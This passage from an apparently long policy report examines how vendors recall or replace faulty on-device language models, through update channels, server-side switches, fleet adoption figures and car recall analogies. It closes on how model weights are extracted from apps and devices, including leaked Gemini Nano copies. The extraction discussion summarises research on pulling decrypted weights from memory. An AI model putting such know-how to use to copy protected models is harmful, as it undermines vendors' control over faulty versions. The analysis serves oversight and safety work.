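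An American order might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. An order telling a provider to stop selling access to a model would probably be easier to defend than one forbidding a researcher to publish the weights, which is another reason to begin with the providers.

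Governments can also make a recall harder by accident. China proposed its own export controls in the autumn of 2026, and Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* describes fears that Beijing might cut off the supply of open models. Such controls would not remove copies already abroad, but they could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a repaired version. American sanctions on Moonshot might have a similar effect if they stopped US providers still running Kimi K3 from asking the company for help with a fault. A government that restricts a developer should therefore make an exception for security fixes.

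## Replacing a model that a vendor manages on the device

A company that builds a model into its own browser or operating system can send a new version through its own update channel, so it doesn't have to persuade an inference provider to replace the model.

Google, Apple and Microsoft all distribute language models this way. The table compares four of their update channels.

| Channel | What brings a new version | What happens to the old file | Who can refuse or remove the model |
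|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | A check each time the browser starts | Chrome stops using it, but Google gives no time for its deletion | Users, through a setting that some lack; administrators, through a policy |
| Gemini Nano on Android | A background update | The phone deletes it within three days if the new one works | Owners of some phones, through a menu for programmers |
| Apple's on-device models | An operating system update | The device removes it during the update or shortly afterwards | Owners who don't install the update |
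| The local model in Microsoft Edge | An automatic download | Edge deletes it if an administrator blocks the model | Administrators, through a policy |

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Gemini Nano is a family of small language models that Google makes for phones and computers. Chrome has offered it on desktop computers since 2024 for tasks such as detecting scams, according to a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. The browser usually downloads the model when a website or feature first needs it. It tests the computer's graphics processor to choose a version, for example one with two billion or four billion weights. If both versions had the same flaw, Google would have to correct both.

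Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes an update that users needn't notice. Chrome looks for a new version of the model at startup, downloads it while the old one keeps working, and then uses the new one from the next request. Because the check happens at startup, someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks could run a faulty model for all that time.

Chrome checks daily for new adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for one task, such as proofreading. If the fault were in the proofreading adapter, Google could correct it within a day or so, even without a browser restart.

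Chrome also deletes the model when disk space runs low or an administrator forbids it, and may do so after 30 days without use. It can delete the model mid-session, and downloads it again only when something requests it. This would make a good recall tool, though Google doesn't present it as one. If Google extended it to withdrawn versions, Chrome could delete a faulty model before a corrected one was ready.

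In February 2026 Google began adding a Chrome setting that deletes Gemini Nano and stops further downloads. Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) found in May that many users still didn't have the setting. If users delete the file by hand, Chrome can download it again. Users also can't stop a download once it has started, as a Google engineer told the developer Mummery (2026) in *What's the best way to prematurely terminate a model download*.

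Lack of disk space should rarely stop a computer from receiving a corrected model. Android Authority reports that a first download needs about 20 gigabytes of free space, but Google waives the initial space check if the computer already has a model.

Administrators can forbid Gemini Nano in Chrome on all the computers they manage, and Chrome then deletes any existing copy. A security guide for US defence systems, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), requires this setting, so computers that follow it should have no copy in Chrome to recall. A broader policy that turns off Chrome's component updates is riskier because it blocks new model downloads but may leave an old model in place.

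Websites can't choose which version of the model they use. When Ellis (2025) asked on a Google forum whether people could install an older model, a Google engineer replied that the browser handles updates and deliberately hides the version from websites' code. A site that depends on a particular behavior of the old model can lose it without warning, but it also can't keep using a withdrawn model.

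### Gemini Nano on Android

On Android phones, a system service called AICore keeps a copy of Gemini Nano that apps share, according to a conference talk summary by AI Engineer (2026). Google's *About Android AICore* lists suggested replies in WhatsApp and summaries of audio recordings among the features AICore supports. Replacing that copy can therefore correct many apps at once, and no app that uses the shared copy can stay on the old version.

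Google's developer page *Gemini Nano* states that AICore keeps the model up to date but gives no schedule. During an update, the phone keeps the old version alongside the new one for up to three days so that it can switch back immediately if the new one causes an error. It then deletes the old version.

Returning a phone to its previous model when a new one crashes is sensible for an ordinary update, but in a recall it could restore the withdrawn model. When the old model is dangerous, the vendor should have the phone turn off the AI features instead.

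Phone owners seem to have less control than Chrome users. When Google extended Gemini Nano to the Pixel 8, 9to5Google found a switch for the on-device features in Developer options, a menu meant for programmers. Android Authority noted that owners of the Pixel 8 Pro, which already had the features, had previously been unable to disable them. Few people are likely to use that menu to refuse a corrected model.

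### Apple's on-device models

Apple replaces its model when the owner updates the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a change log for app developers, lists one new model with iOS 26.4 and another with iOS 27. Apple released the first on 24 March 2026 (applech2, 2026) and scheduled the second for 14 September (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). Those dates are 174 days apart, which is too long to leave a serious flaw unfixed.

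An owner can refuse a new model by staying on the old operating system, but then misses the update's other fixes. A phone on iOS 26.3, for example, still has the model that came with iOS 26.0. Apple says that once the owner updates, the device downloads the new models and removes the older ones. The reach of a correction sent this way depends mostly on how many owners update and how soon.

Apple may be able to replace a model faster than its release dates suggest. Neowin's *You can reclaim up to 7GB iPhone storage by disabling Apple Intelligence* explains that Apple stores its AI models through a system called MobileAsset, which can update them without a full system update.

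In October 2025 Apple also seems to have made a server-side fix for a fault that had stopped some new iPhones from downloading the models. *Apple Intelligence Issue on iPhone 17 and iPhone Air Models Now Fixed* (2025), a repost of a MacRumors report, says that the fix applied automatically. Apple never explained the cause. The episode shows that Apple can change how models reach phones without waiting for a new iOS release, but not that it can put corrected weights on a phone that stays on an old version.

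A correction may also involve more than one model. Apple's most capable on-device model needs 12 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on the iPhone 17 Pro but not the standard iPhone 17, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026).

Removing the models became harder with iOS 27. In iOS 26, a single switch turns off Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features. On iOS 27, owners have to turn features off separately, according to Engadget's *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features*. Even then, the phone keeps the files in case the owner changes their mind, according to Engadget's *How much storage does Apple Intelligence use on your iPhone?*. Owners can free the space by setting Siri to a different variety of English from the phone's, such as Canadian English, but Engadget warns that a later update might stop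 this from working.

Some Mac users run RemoveMacAI, an open-source tool that deletes the models and prevents macOS from downloading them again. These users no longer need a corrected model. But an iPhone owner who has only turned the features off still has a ready-to-use copy, which counts as part of the installed base.

Employers can turn off individual features on the devices they manage. An Apple product manager confirmed in the forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management* that employers can't limit staff to the features that run on the device.

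### Microsoft's two channels

Windows Update is one of two ways Microsoft delivers models to a Copilot+ PC, a Windows computer with a dedicated AI processor. It installs what Microsoft calls AI components, which include Phi Silica, a small language model. New versions install automatically, like other Windows updates, and appear in the computer's update history. An owner who pauses Windows updates would probably delay a corrected model too.

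The Edge browser downloads its own model. Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model* describes a policy that lets an administrator block this model and delete any copy already on the computer. The change takes effect without a browser restart. A company could therefore remove a faulty model from its computers without waiting for Microsoft to repair it.

The policy applies only to Edge, so Phi Silica and the other Windows components would stay installed. The administrator also has to learn of the fault before applying it. Microsoft would have to send an update to remove the model from unmanaged home computers.

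### New weights, new software or a switch

Replacing the weights is the most thorough correction, but usually the slowest. The vendor has to train and test a new model, then send a large file to every device. Sending 4 gigabytes to 100 million computers means moving 400 petabytes. Chrome downloads the whole file for every model update. According to Google, the weights can differ greatly between versions, and calculating the changes and applying them can be slow for such large files.

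Changing the software around the model can be quicker, because a filter or an instruction is much smaller than the model and needs no training of the main weights. In February 2026, for example, Apple listed improved guardrails separately from its new model. Guardrails are checks that block unsuitable requests and answers, and Apple wanted them to block fewer harmless ones. But both the guardrails and the new model came with an operating system update, so phones without the update got neither.

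App makers can sometimes act sooner than Apple. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* suggests that an app fetch its prompts, the instructions it gives the model, from the app maker's server each time it starts. If a recipe app began to suggest dangerous ingredients, its maker could add a warning to the prompt the same day. The new prompt would reach anyone who opened the app while online, whatever their version of iOS, but it wouldn't help other apps that use the same model.

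With a server-side switch, the device periodically downloads a list of the features to offer from the vendor's server, and the vendor can turn off the model's features by changing that list. This could work within hours on every connected device that already has the switch built in, including phones with an old operating system. A phone in flight mode wouldn't receive the change, and the weights stay on the disk whether or not the change arrives.

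Turning off a feature works well when the fault is confined to that feature. If Gemini Nano wrote misleading summaries, Google could turn off summaries and leave translation running. Turning off one feature works much less well against a backdoor, because every other feature that uses the same weights might have the backdoor too. The vendor would have to turn off all of them until it had replaced the model.

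Apple runs the larger models behind Siri AI and Image Playground on its servers, so it can correct them for everyone at once without changing anything on the device. Users may not know which parts of a feature run on the phone, so a recall notice should name the affected features as well as the model.

### Apple suspends AI summaries of the news

Apple turned off part of an AI feature in January 2025, after the feature had put false headlines under the names of news organisations. The feature condenses several notifications from an app into a line or two. In December 2024, iPhone users received a summary of BBC News alerts containing the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this.

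The BBC complained to Apple. It couldn't correct the error because its alerts were accurate and the mistake arose on the phone. It also couldn't see which readers had received the false version. More errors followed, including a summary that called the darts player Luke Littler world champion before he had played the final.

Apple first promised to show more clearly when a notification was an AI summary. In mid-January it suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3. Apple included the same change in the public release of iOS 18.3 on 27 January, about six weeks after the BBC's complaint became public.

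The update stopped the phone from summarising alerts from those apps and italicised its summaries of other apps' alerts to distinguish them from ordinary notifications. Apple didn't announce a new model, so the suspension was a change to the software around the model.

Apple turned off the summaries through an operating system update rather than a server-side switch. Phones that stayed on iOS 18.2 could continue to produce false headlines unless their owners turned the summaries off. Six weeks is a long time to leave a false report of a suicide attempt possible, particularly when the remedy was to turn off a feature. A server-side switch for each category of app could have stopped the false headlines within days.

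The same update also put Apple's AI on more phones. According to MacRumors' *Save 7GB of iPhone Storage Just by Toggling This Switch*, Apple Intelligence was on by default from iOS 18.3 onwards, whereas owners previously had to turn it on. Apple thus stopped one harmful use of the model in an update that probably led more people to use it for other things.

Summaries for news apps returned with iOS 26 later in 2025. Apple let owners choose which app categories to include and warned that a summary could change the meaning of a headline. Apple still lists notification summaries as an iOS 27 feature, and owners can turn them off for all apps or for individual ones.

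Apple has replaced the on-device model at least twice since the feature returned, and says the newer versions follow instructions more accurately. That is encouraging, but a model can follow an instruction to shorten three headlines and still combine them into a false summary. A better test would be to run the alerts that caused the original errors, and many similar ones, through each new model and count the false summaries.

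### What a replacement can break

A new model can disable adapters that other companies trained for the old one. Suppose one weight in the old model is 0.6 and a company's task would go better with 0.5, so training gives the adapter a correction of −0.1. If the vendor then installs a new model with 0.2 in that position, the old adapter would change it to 0.1, a value that nobody chose or tested. The same thing would happen at millions of other positions.

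Google trains the adapters that Chrome's own functions use, so it can supply new ones with each new model. Apple left the retraining to app makers. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple advised them to collect 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. App makers also needed a separate adapter for each version of the training software, as long as their users had different versions of the operating system.

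With iOS 27, Apple ended support for these adapters. In the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer whose apps used them asked when Apple would release the training software for the new model, and Apple replied that it no longer supported adapters. In *Adapter Problem*, an Apple engineer gave alex_und3r the same answer and suggested using the model as it is or supplying a different one with the app.

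That advice could make later recalls harder. A separate model supplied by an app maker is outside Apple's update channel, so Apple can't correct it along with its own. If fifty app makers each ship a copy of the same open-weight model and it turns out to have a backdoor, the model's developer will have to find all fifty and persuade each to release an update.

Apps without adapters can also be affected, because the new model may answer the same prompt differently. Apple tells developers to record their prompts' outputs before it removes the old model, which it provides for comparison only during the test period. A third-party guide, *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, lists lower accuracy after a system update as a known problem with adapters, and notes that Apple offers no way to keep an app on a particular model version.

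Developers usually have some time to prepare for a new model. Apple listed the iOS 26.4 model in February and released it in late March, and it gave about three months' notice of the iOS 27 model. In an urgent recall, developers might get no notice. An app that sorts patients' messages by urgency could then misplace some of them because Apple replaced the model to fix an unrelated fault. This risk is a reason to turn off the affected feature first and give app makers a few days with the new weights, but not a good reason to leave a dangerous model in place.

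A faulty replacement goes out through the same channel as a good one and can reach just as many devices. The vendor can limit the damage by sending each replacement to a small group of devices first. Suppose a new model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 requests, and each phone makes ten requests a day. There would be about one dangerous answer a day among 10,000 phones, and about 10,000 a day among 100 million phones.

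A wrong answer can prompt a return to the earlier model only if someone notices it. Google says that the personal data AICore processes never leaves the phone, which is good for privacy but means that Google can't check the conversations for mistakes. Software can easily detect a crash, but a false summary looks like any other summary, so the vendor may learn of it only when the user complains. By then the phone may have deleted the earlier model, which it keeps for only three days.

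## How much of a device fleet takes an update

When a vendor sends out a corrected model, some devices install it within days and others never do. Apple and Google publish the share of phones on each version of their operating systems, which gives a rough idea of how quickly devices update. Carmakers in the United States have to report how many cars on a fixed list have received the fix for a particular fault, which is a more useful measure for a recall.

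### How fast iPhones take a new version

Apple measures iOS adoption among iPhones that use its App Store on a single day. On 12 February 2026, 150 days after the release of iOS 26, 66% of them were running it, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) puts the share at 79% on 7 June, 115 days later. iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026) and 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (2026) also report the shares still on older versions.

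| iPhones counted | On iOS 26 in February | On iOS 26 in June | On iOS 18 in June | On something older in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced in the last four years | 74% | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| All | 66% | 79% | 14% | 7% |

In the about sixteen weeks between the two counts, the share of all iPhones on an older version fell by nearly four-tenths, from 34% to 21%. Part of that drop probably came from owners who bought a new phone instead of updating the old one, which may now be unused with the old model still on it.

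iOS 18 spread at a similar pace the year before. In June 2025, 88% of recent iPhones were running it, according to heise's *Apple provides initial figures for iOS 26* (2026). If iOS 27 spreads at the same pace, about a quarter of recent iPhones will still lack the update and its new model in mid-February 2027.

Outsiders would struggle to follow a recall through Apple's iOS adoption figures. Daring Fireball's *Let's Keep an Eye on Apple's Own iOS Adoption Numbers* (2026) notes that Apple seems to update them only twice a year, in the winter and just before its June conference. Other counts can be badly wrong. Faulty numbers from the web statistics company StatCounter caused what heise calls great confusion about iOS 26 before Apple published its February figures.

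Apple's figures also combine every release of iOS 26, so a phone still on iOS 26.0 counts towards the 79% even though it has the earlier on-device model. The new model came with iOS 26.4, which had been available for 75 days by 7 June. The share of phones with the new model must have been lower than 79%, but Apple's figures don't show by how much.

Apple says it counts devices that "transacted on the App Store", and Pixel Envy's *Apple Updates Its Own iOS Version Figures* (2026) notes that the meaning of "transacted" isn't entirely clear. Whatever it means, the count leaves out phones that had no contact with the store that day, and rarely used phones are probably less likely to be up to date. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 iPhones appear in the count, and 79% of those, or 711 phones, are on iOS 26. If the 100 missing phones are all on older versions, the true share is 71%.

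### Phones that have the model and phones that don't

A recall concerns only the devices that hold the model, but adoption figures for an operating system also count many that don't. Apple Intelligence needs an iPhone 15 Pro or a newer phone. An iPhone too old for iOS 26 lowers Apple's overall adoption figure, but it has no model to replace. Even the four-year group includes the iPhone 14 and the standard iPhone 15, which can't run Apple Intelligence.

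The published figure of 86% for recent iPhones with iOS 26 is compatible with quite different results for a recall. Suppose 60 of every 100 recent iPhones can run the model. If 54 of those 60 and 32 of the other 40 have iOS 26, the total is 86, and a correction sent with iOS 26 has reached 90% of the phones that can run the model. If 48 of the 60 and 38 of the other 40 have it, the total is still 86, but the correction has reached only 80% of those phones. The second pattern could arise if some owners of newer phones avoided updates because they didn't want more AI features.

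Android's version shares look much worse. According to Google, Android 16 was on 7.5% of devices on 1 December 2025, nearly six months after its release. Android 15, the most common version, was on 19.3%. Google publishes these figures irregularly in Android Studio, its program for app developers, according to heise's *New numbers on version distribution*. Android Authority's *Android 16 is off to a strong start in Google's latest usage* (2026) reports that the previous figures dated from April 2025.

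TelemetryDeck's *Android Version Market Share in 2025* (2025) puts Android 16 at 35.47% at the end of November, almost five times Google's figure. TelemetryDeck collects usage statistics for app makers, so it presumably counts only phones that run its customers' apps, and these may be newer than average. Its share for Android 16 also rose by almost 30 percentage points in October and November, so two counts taken a few weeks apart could differ widely even with the same method.

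AICore updates Gemini Nano in the background, so a phone on Android 15 may have the latest version. Neither figure therefore measures how many phones have the current model. The low share for Android 16 would be alarming if Google delivered Gemini Nano with the operating system, as Apple usually does with its own model, but it is a poor guide to how far a correction to Gemini Nano would spread.

Version shares for Windows and Chrome have the same limitation. Windows counts include computers without a dedicated AI processor, which don't have Phi Silica, and Chrome counts cover the browser but not its separate copy of Gemini Nano. Measuring a recall's reach requires the number of devices on each version of the model. Apple, Google and Microsoft don't appear to publish that number, though each is well placed to collect it.

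### Devices that miss an update

Some devices are too old for updates. In June 2026, 7% of all iPhones were on a version older than iOS 18, compared with 3% of recent ones. Few of these phones can run Apple's model, so they hardly matter to a recall today. But Apple will eventually stop supporting the phones that can run it. An owner who keeps an iPhone 15 Pro after that will have whichever model came with its last update, though Apple could send one more update for a serious fault.

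Employers keep other devices on a fixed version while they test the next one. Suppose a hospital keeps 5,000 tablets on an old version because its patient records app hasn't passed testing on the new one. None of the tablets gets the correction, but one administrator can decide to install it on all of them. A vendor with a list of its business customers would do well to write to them before contacting individual owners.

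Individual owners are harder to persuade, because they may have turned off updates for a reason, such as a slow connection or an earlier update that broke something. A laptop that has been offline for months also misses the update, although it does no harm until somebody uses it.

Country matters as well, because phones may never have downloaded the model in countries where the vendor doesn't offer its AI features. Counting them makes a correction look more successful than it is, since they may run the newest operating system without ever having had a faulty model.

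### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Cars provide the best official record of a remote correction. On 12 December 2023 the carmaker Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because drivers could misuse Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Autopilot adjusts speed to traffic and helps steer, but the driver must keep both hands on the wheel and watch the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers cars built over more than eleven years.

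NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but chose to recall the cars to settle the matter.

Tesla sent the correction over the air, so no owner had to visit a workshop. According to *Tesla's Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the rollout started with cars that had a cabin camera and one of two generations of Autopilot computer. The new software gave drivers more prominent warnings, checked their attention more often and suspended Autopilot for those who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Like Apple's suspension of news summaries, the update changed the controls around an automated system, and Tesla mentions no new driving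 model in its filing.

Tesla then had to report its progress every quarter. The table takes its counts from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

| End of | Cars remedied | Share of the recall | Cars left |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
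| June 2025 | 2,002,587 | 98.6% | 28,633 |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Tesla reached about 90% of the cars in less than sixteen weeks, then took almost two years to reach another 9%. In the last three months of 2025 it reached only 1,858 more cars. At that rate, reaching the remaining 23,728 would take more than three years.

Some of those cars probably no longer exist. Tesla's reports have a column for vehicles that were scrapped, exported or stolen, and another for those whose owners couldn't be reached because the notice was undeliverable. Both columns show zero in every quarter, which is hard to believe for two million cars, some of them more than ten years old. If Tesla had taken scrapped cars out of the total, its completion rate would probably have been higher. The "remedied" column counts installations, but it also includes cars that needed no fix on inspection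 and cars returned to inventory.

Similarly, Tesla's software recall for a fault in detecting an unlatched bonnet had reached 1,836,632 of 1,849,638 cars (99.3%) by the end of June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

Recalls that need a physical repair go more slowly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) covers 487 Teslas with an air bag that might tear as it inflates, which presumably takes a workshop visit to fix. Tesla had dealt with 122 of them (25%) by its first quarterly report and 365 (75%) by its sixth, while the Autopilot recall had reached 98.6% by its sixth. One recall of 487 cars is too small to give a typical rate for workshop repairs, but one would expect them to be slower because owners have to book an appointment and give up the car for a few hours.

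A high completion rate can also be misleading if the list of affected vehicles is incomplete. In February 2025 Volvo Trucks recalled 13 electric trucks that might have loose hardware inside their battery packs. It expanded the recall three times, to 174 trucks by July, and NHTSA is examining how Volvo and several other companies decided which vehicles to include. If Volvo had repaired the first 13 before expanding the recall, it could have reported 100% completion after reaching 7% of the trucks it eventually listed. A phone vendor could similarly leave affected phones off its list when an AI model comes in several sizes.

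### Whether Tesla's fix worked

NHTSA closed its original Autopilot investigation in April 2024 because Tesla had recalled the cars. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. At the same time, the agency opened a new inquiry because cars with the new software were still crashing (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

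NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla on 6 May, lists 20 such crashes. In nine, the car hit something or someone ahead of it. In six, it lost grip or control, mostly on slippery roads. In the other five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

Twenty crashes among nearly two million cars don't prove that the fix failed, because it could have prevented many others. A fair test would compare crashes per mile with and without the new software, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage it would need to do this.

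The agency's test is more direct evidence of a problem. Its engineers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between cars before and after the update in when they began warning an inattentive driver. The test was preliminary and doesn't show how the cars behaved with the camera uncovered, but it raises doubts about the update's effect on older Teslas that have no cabin camera.

One part of Tesla's correction, an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of a stalk, also did nothing until the driver turned it on. Drivers normally pull the stalk twice. If they then turn the wheel by accident, they can cancel Autosteer but leave the cruise control running, and may not realise that they are now steering the car themselves. With the single-pull option on, an accidental turn cancels both, and the car slows noticeably, which alerts the driver.

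Tesla left the option off by default in updated cars, and drivers could turn it on or off even while driving. The official completion rate was 98.8% by the end of 2025, but if 10% of drivers with the update had turned the option on, this part of the fix would have been working in about 10% of the recalled cars (0.988 × 0.10). This part was meant to prevent the kind of mistake behind five of the 20 crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla when it sent the update to each car, when the car installed it, and how many cars had the option on.

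Tesla later changed the sensitivity of another part of the fix, which monitors drivers just after they start Autopilot. The letter doesn't say whether this made the monitoring stricter or more lenient. Either way, the completion count would stay the same, because a car that has received a fix still counts as "remedied" even if a later update weakens the fix.

NHTSA doesn't appear to have published an outcome by the start of December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. Tesla's recall successfully delivered the software, but it is still unclear how far the update corrected the behaviour that led to the recall.

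### A fix on every car that still falls short

Remote updates can correct a dangerous fault. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose power steering and sent them a software update to address the voltage problem that caused the fault. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, and The EV Report says the agency cited a fall in complaints after the update.

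Complaints are a reasonable measure of that fault because drivers notice when a steering wheel becomes heavy, but a distracted driver has little reason to report that a warning came too late, so they are a poor measure of inattention. Most faults in a language model, such as false summaries, are just as easy to miss, so a fall in complaints after an update might mean only that people have stopped looking for mistakes.

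Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could correct its cars more easily than Tesla because it owned all of them. Some of the cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed the following month, confirms that every affected vehicle had received the update.

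Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more illegal passes that November, after Waymo had said a software update fixed the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update.

The incident counts before and after the update are hard to compare because NHTSA doesn't give the distance Waymo's cars drove in each period, and more driving would produce more incidents at the same rate. Waymo said it believed the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers, which could be true even if they still sometimes passed a stopped bus. But the update was supposed to make the cars stay put until the bus had finished its stop, and a large number of later incidents is strong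 evidence that it didn't do so reliably.

The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving. This would have kept the taxis away from most school buses there at the riskiest times, whether or not the new software worked. Waymo could then have tested the new software with staged bus stops before returning the cars to those areas.

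## Models copied out of devices

An update replaces the copy of a model inside a vendor's product, but it doesn't change a copy that someone has taken out and saved elsewhere. Security researchers call this kind of copying extraction. Whoever holds an extracted copy can run it, alter it or publish it like any open-weight model.

### Why a device can't easily hide a model

A vendor can encrypt a model file so that nobody can use it without a key. But an ordinary processor can't run a language model on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the device has to decrypt them into its memory first. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves the model exposed while it runs.

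A vendor that ships a model on a device is trying to keep the model from the device's owner, who has the device in hand and can try to copy the model as often as they like. Most security software is designed to protect the owner from outsiders instead.

How hard a model is to extract depends on where it is stored. Everyone who downloads an app also gets any model file packed inside it. On a desktop computer, owners can open most folders. On a phone, the operating system keeps apps away from each other's files and memory, so an attacker has to defeat it first, which is sometimes possible. *FlexServe* (2026), which describes a system for protecting language models on phones, notes that Android relies on the Linux kernel, a program with 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported security flaws. Many of those flaws presumably have fixes by now, but a phone that no longer gets updates will lack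 the recent ones.

### Models inside Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large count of unprotected models. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, of which 1,468 ran machine-learning models on the phone. The researchers checked whether the model files looked encrypted, since encrypted data looks almost random while an ordinary model file has measurable patterns. Models in 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) had no encryption. Google Play apps had the lowest encryption rate, at 26%.

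The researchers next tested whether encryption helped. They chose 82 apps, ran them on their own phones and looked for the decrypted model in memory, allowing two hours per app. They couldn't get a protected model to run in 53 of the apps, for example because the app required a local bank account. They obtained models from 18 of the remaining 29.

The paper gives this success rate as 66%, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats the figure, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. The rows of the paper's table add up to 19 out of 30, or 63%, which doesn't match its total either. These errors make little difference, but counting the 53 apps that dropped out as failures would lower the rate to 22%. The researchers also favoured popular models when choosing the Chinese apps, so none of these percentages describes apps in general.

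The 18 models, with the same protection, were in 347 apps, because many app makers buy from the same few suppliers. Those apps make up 40% of the 866 apps with protected models, although the paper prints 43%. One of the models, which checks that a camera is pointing at a live person, was in 81 apps. An attacker would have to extract it only once, but if it had a fault, its supplier would need all 81 apps to take a corrected version.

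Some suppliers' licences used online authorisation, which required a device to identify itself to the supplier before using the model. The supplier could have enforced a recall by refusing devices that asked for the withdrawn version. Offline licences, which one supplier sold for $50,000 to $200,000 a year, gave no such control. Neither kind of licence would stop an extracted copy, because the copy can run without the supplier's software.

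### What later studies add

The models that the researchers extracted in 2020 did jobs such as recognising faces and reading bank cards, and the largest was about 20 megabytes. A language model is often a hundred times that size, so the 2020 results don't necessarily apply to language models.

Later results for app models are mixed. *NeuroDeX* reports that a newer extraction tool, DeMistify, ran 82.73% of the models it was tried on. But *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 method failed on nearly half of several apps with encrypted models. Some apps used unfamiliar decryption software, and some copied models lacked the descriptions needed to use them. The two results come from different tools and apps, so they don't show whether protection is improving.

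*SoK*, a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), calls model theft "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption and file formats. It finds that most research concerns image recognition and describes the security of language models as unexplored, which slightly overstates the gap, since the survey covers two systems for protecting language models on phones. It does not count how many apps leave a language model unprotected, so the 2020 figures have no modern equivalent for language models, which matter most here.

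Researchers have proposed plenty of defences against model theft. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that half the defence papers dealt with model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Getting developers to use the defences is harder. Sun and colleagues had warned 12 companies about their exposed models, and two of the five that replied said they had no practical way to protect them.

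### Gemini Nano on Hugging Face

Gemini Nano is the clearest public case of a language model leaving a vendor's product. In mid-2024 Google was testing it in Chrome Canary, an early version of the browser for trying new features. In *Chrome Prompt Playground*, the programmer Willison (2024) describes finding the model, a file of about 1.7 GB, in a folder on his computer.

Around June 2024, a Hugging Face user called wave-on-discord uploaded a 1.78-gigabyte weights file labelled as Google's Gemini Nano. Another user, oongaboongahacker, posted a file of the same size under the same label. The uploaders may not have had to break any encryption, since one model page, *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, reports that the file loads in separate software.

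People may know little about an extracted model. The same page's author first warned that this one was a base model, which lacks the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. The author then noticed that it seemed to have some of that training, and no longer knew what the adapter was for. Someone who downloads such a copy is unlikely to know which faults Google has since corrected.

The copies of Gemini Nano stayed online. The first had 102 likes by November 2024. In January 2026 another user, SanFengLee, apparently began uploading six more files to *gemini-nano-from-chrome*. A page headed *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* was still online in July 2026.

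Neither Google nor Hugging Face appears to have removed these copies, and it is unclear whether Google ever asked for their removal. Hugging Face's public index of takedown requests ends in October 2023, so a later request wouldn't appear there. Google would have had a better argument for removal than Meta has against most re-uploads of Llama, because it hadn't released Gemini Nano for redistribution. It may have decided the copies weren't worth pursuing. By 2026 its open-weight Gemma 4 family included versions for phones, so anyone who wanted a small Google model could legally download a newer one.

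The uploaded copies do not receive Google's regular updates to Gemini Nano. Later versions have also become easier to find. Android Authority reported in May 2026 that Chrome downloads the model to desktop computers by default, so many computer owners could copy each new version.

Nobody seems to have documented a similar publication of weights taken from Apple's devices, but Apple itself gave some model files to developers. Its toolkit for training adapters included "model assets" that matched a particular version of its system model. These presumably contained the model's weights, because training an adapter requires them. Developers needed Apple's permission to put an adapter into an app, but not to train one or test it locally.

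Apple is dropping adapters with iOS 27, which removes its main reason to give developers the weights of newer models. But developers who downloaded the older files may still have them, and updating their phones won't change those files.

### Defences and what they cost

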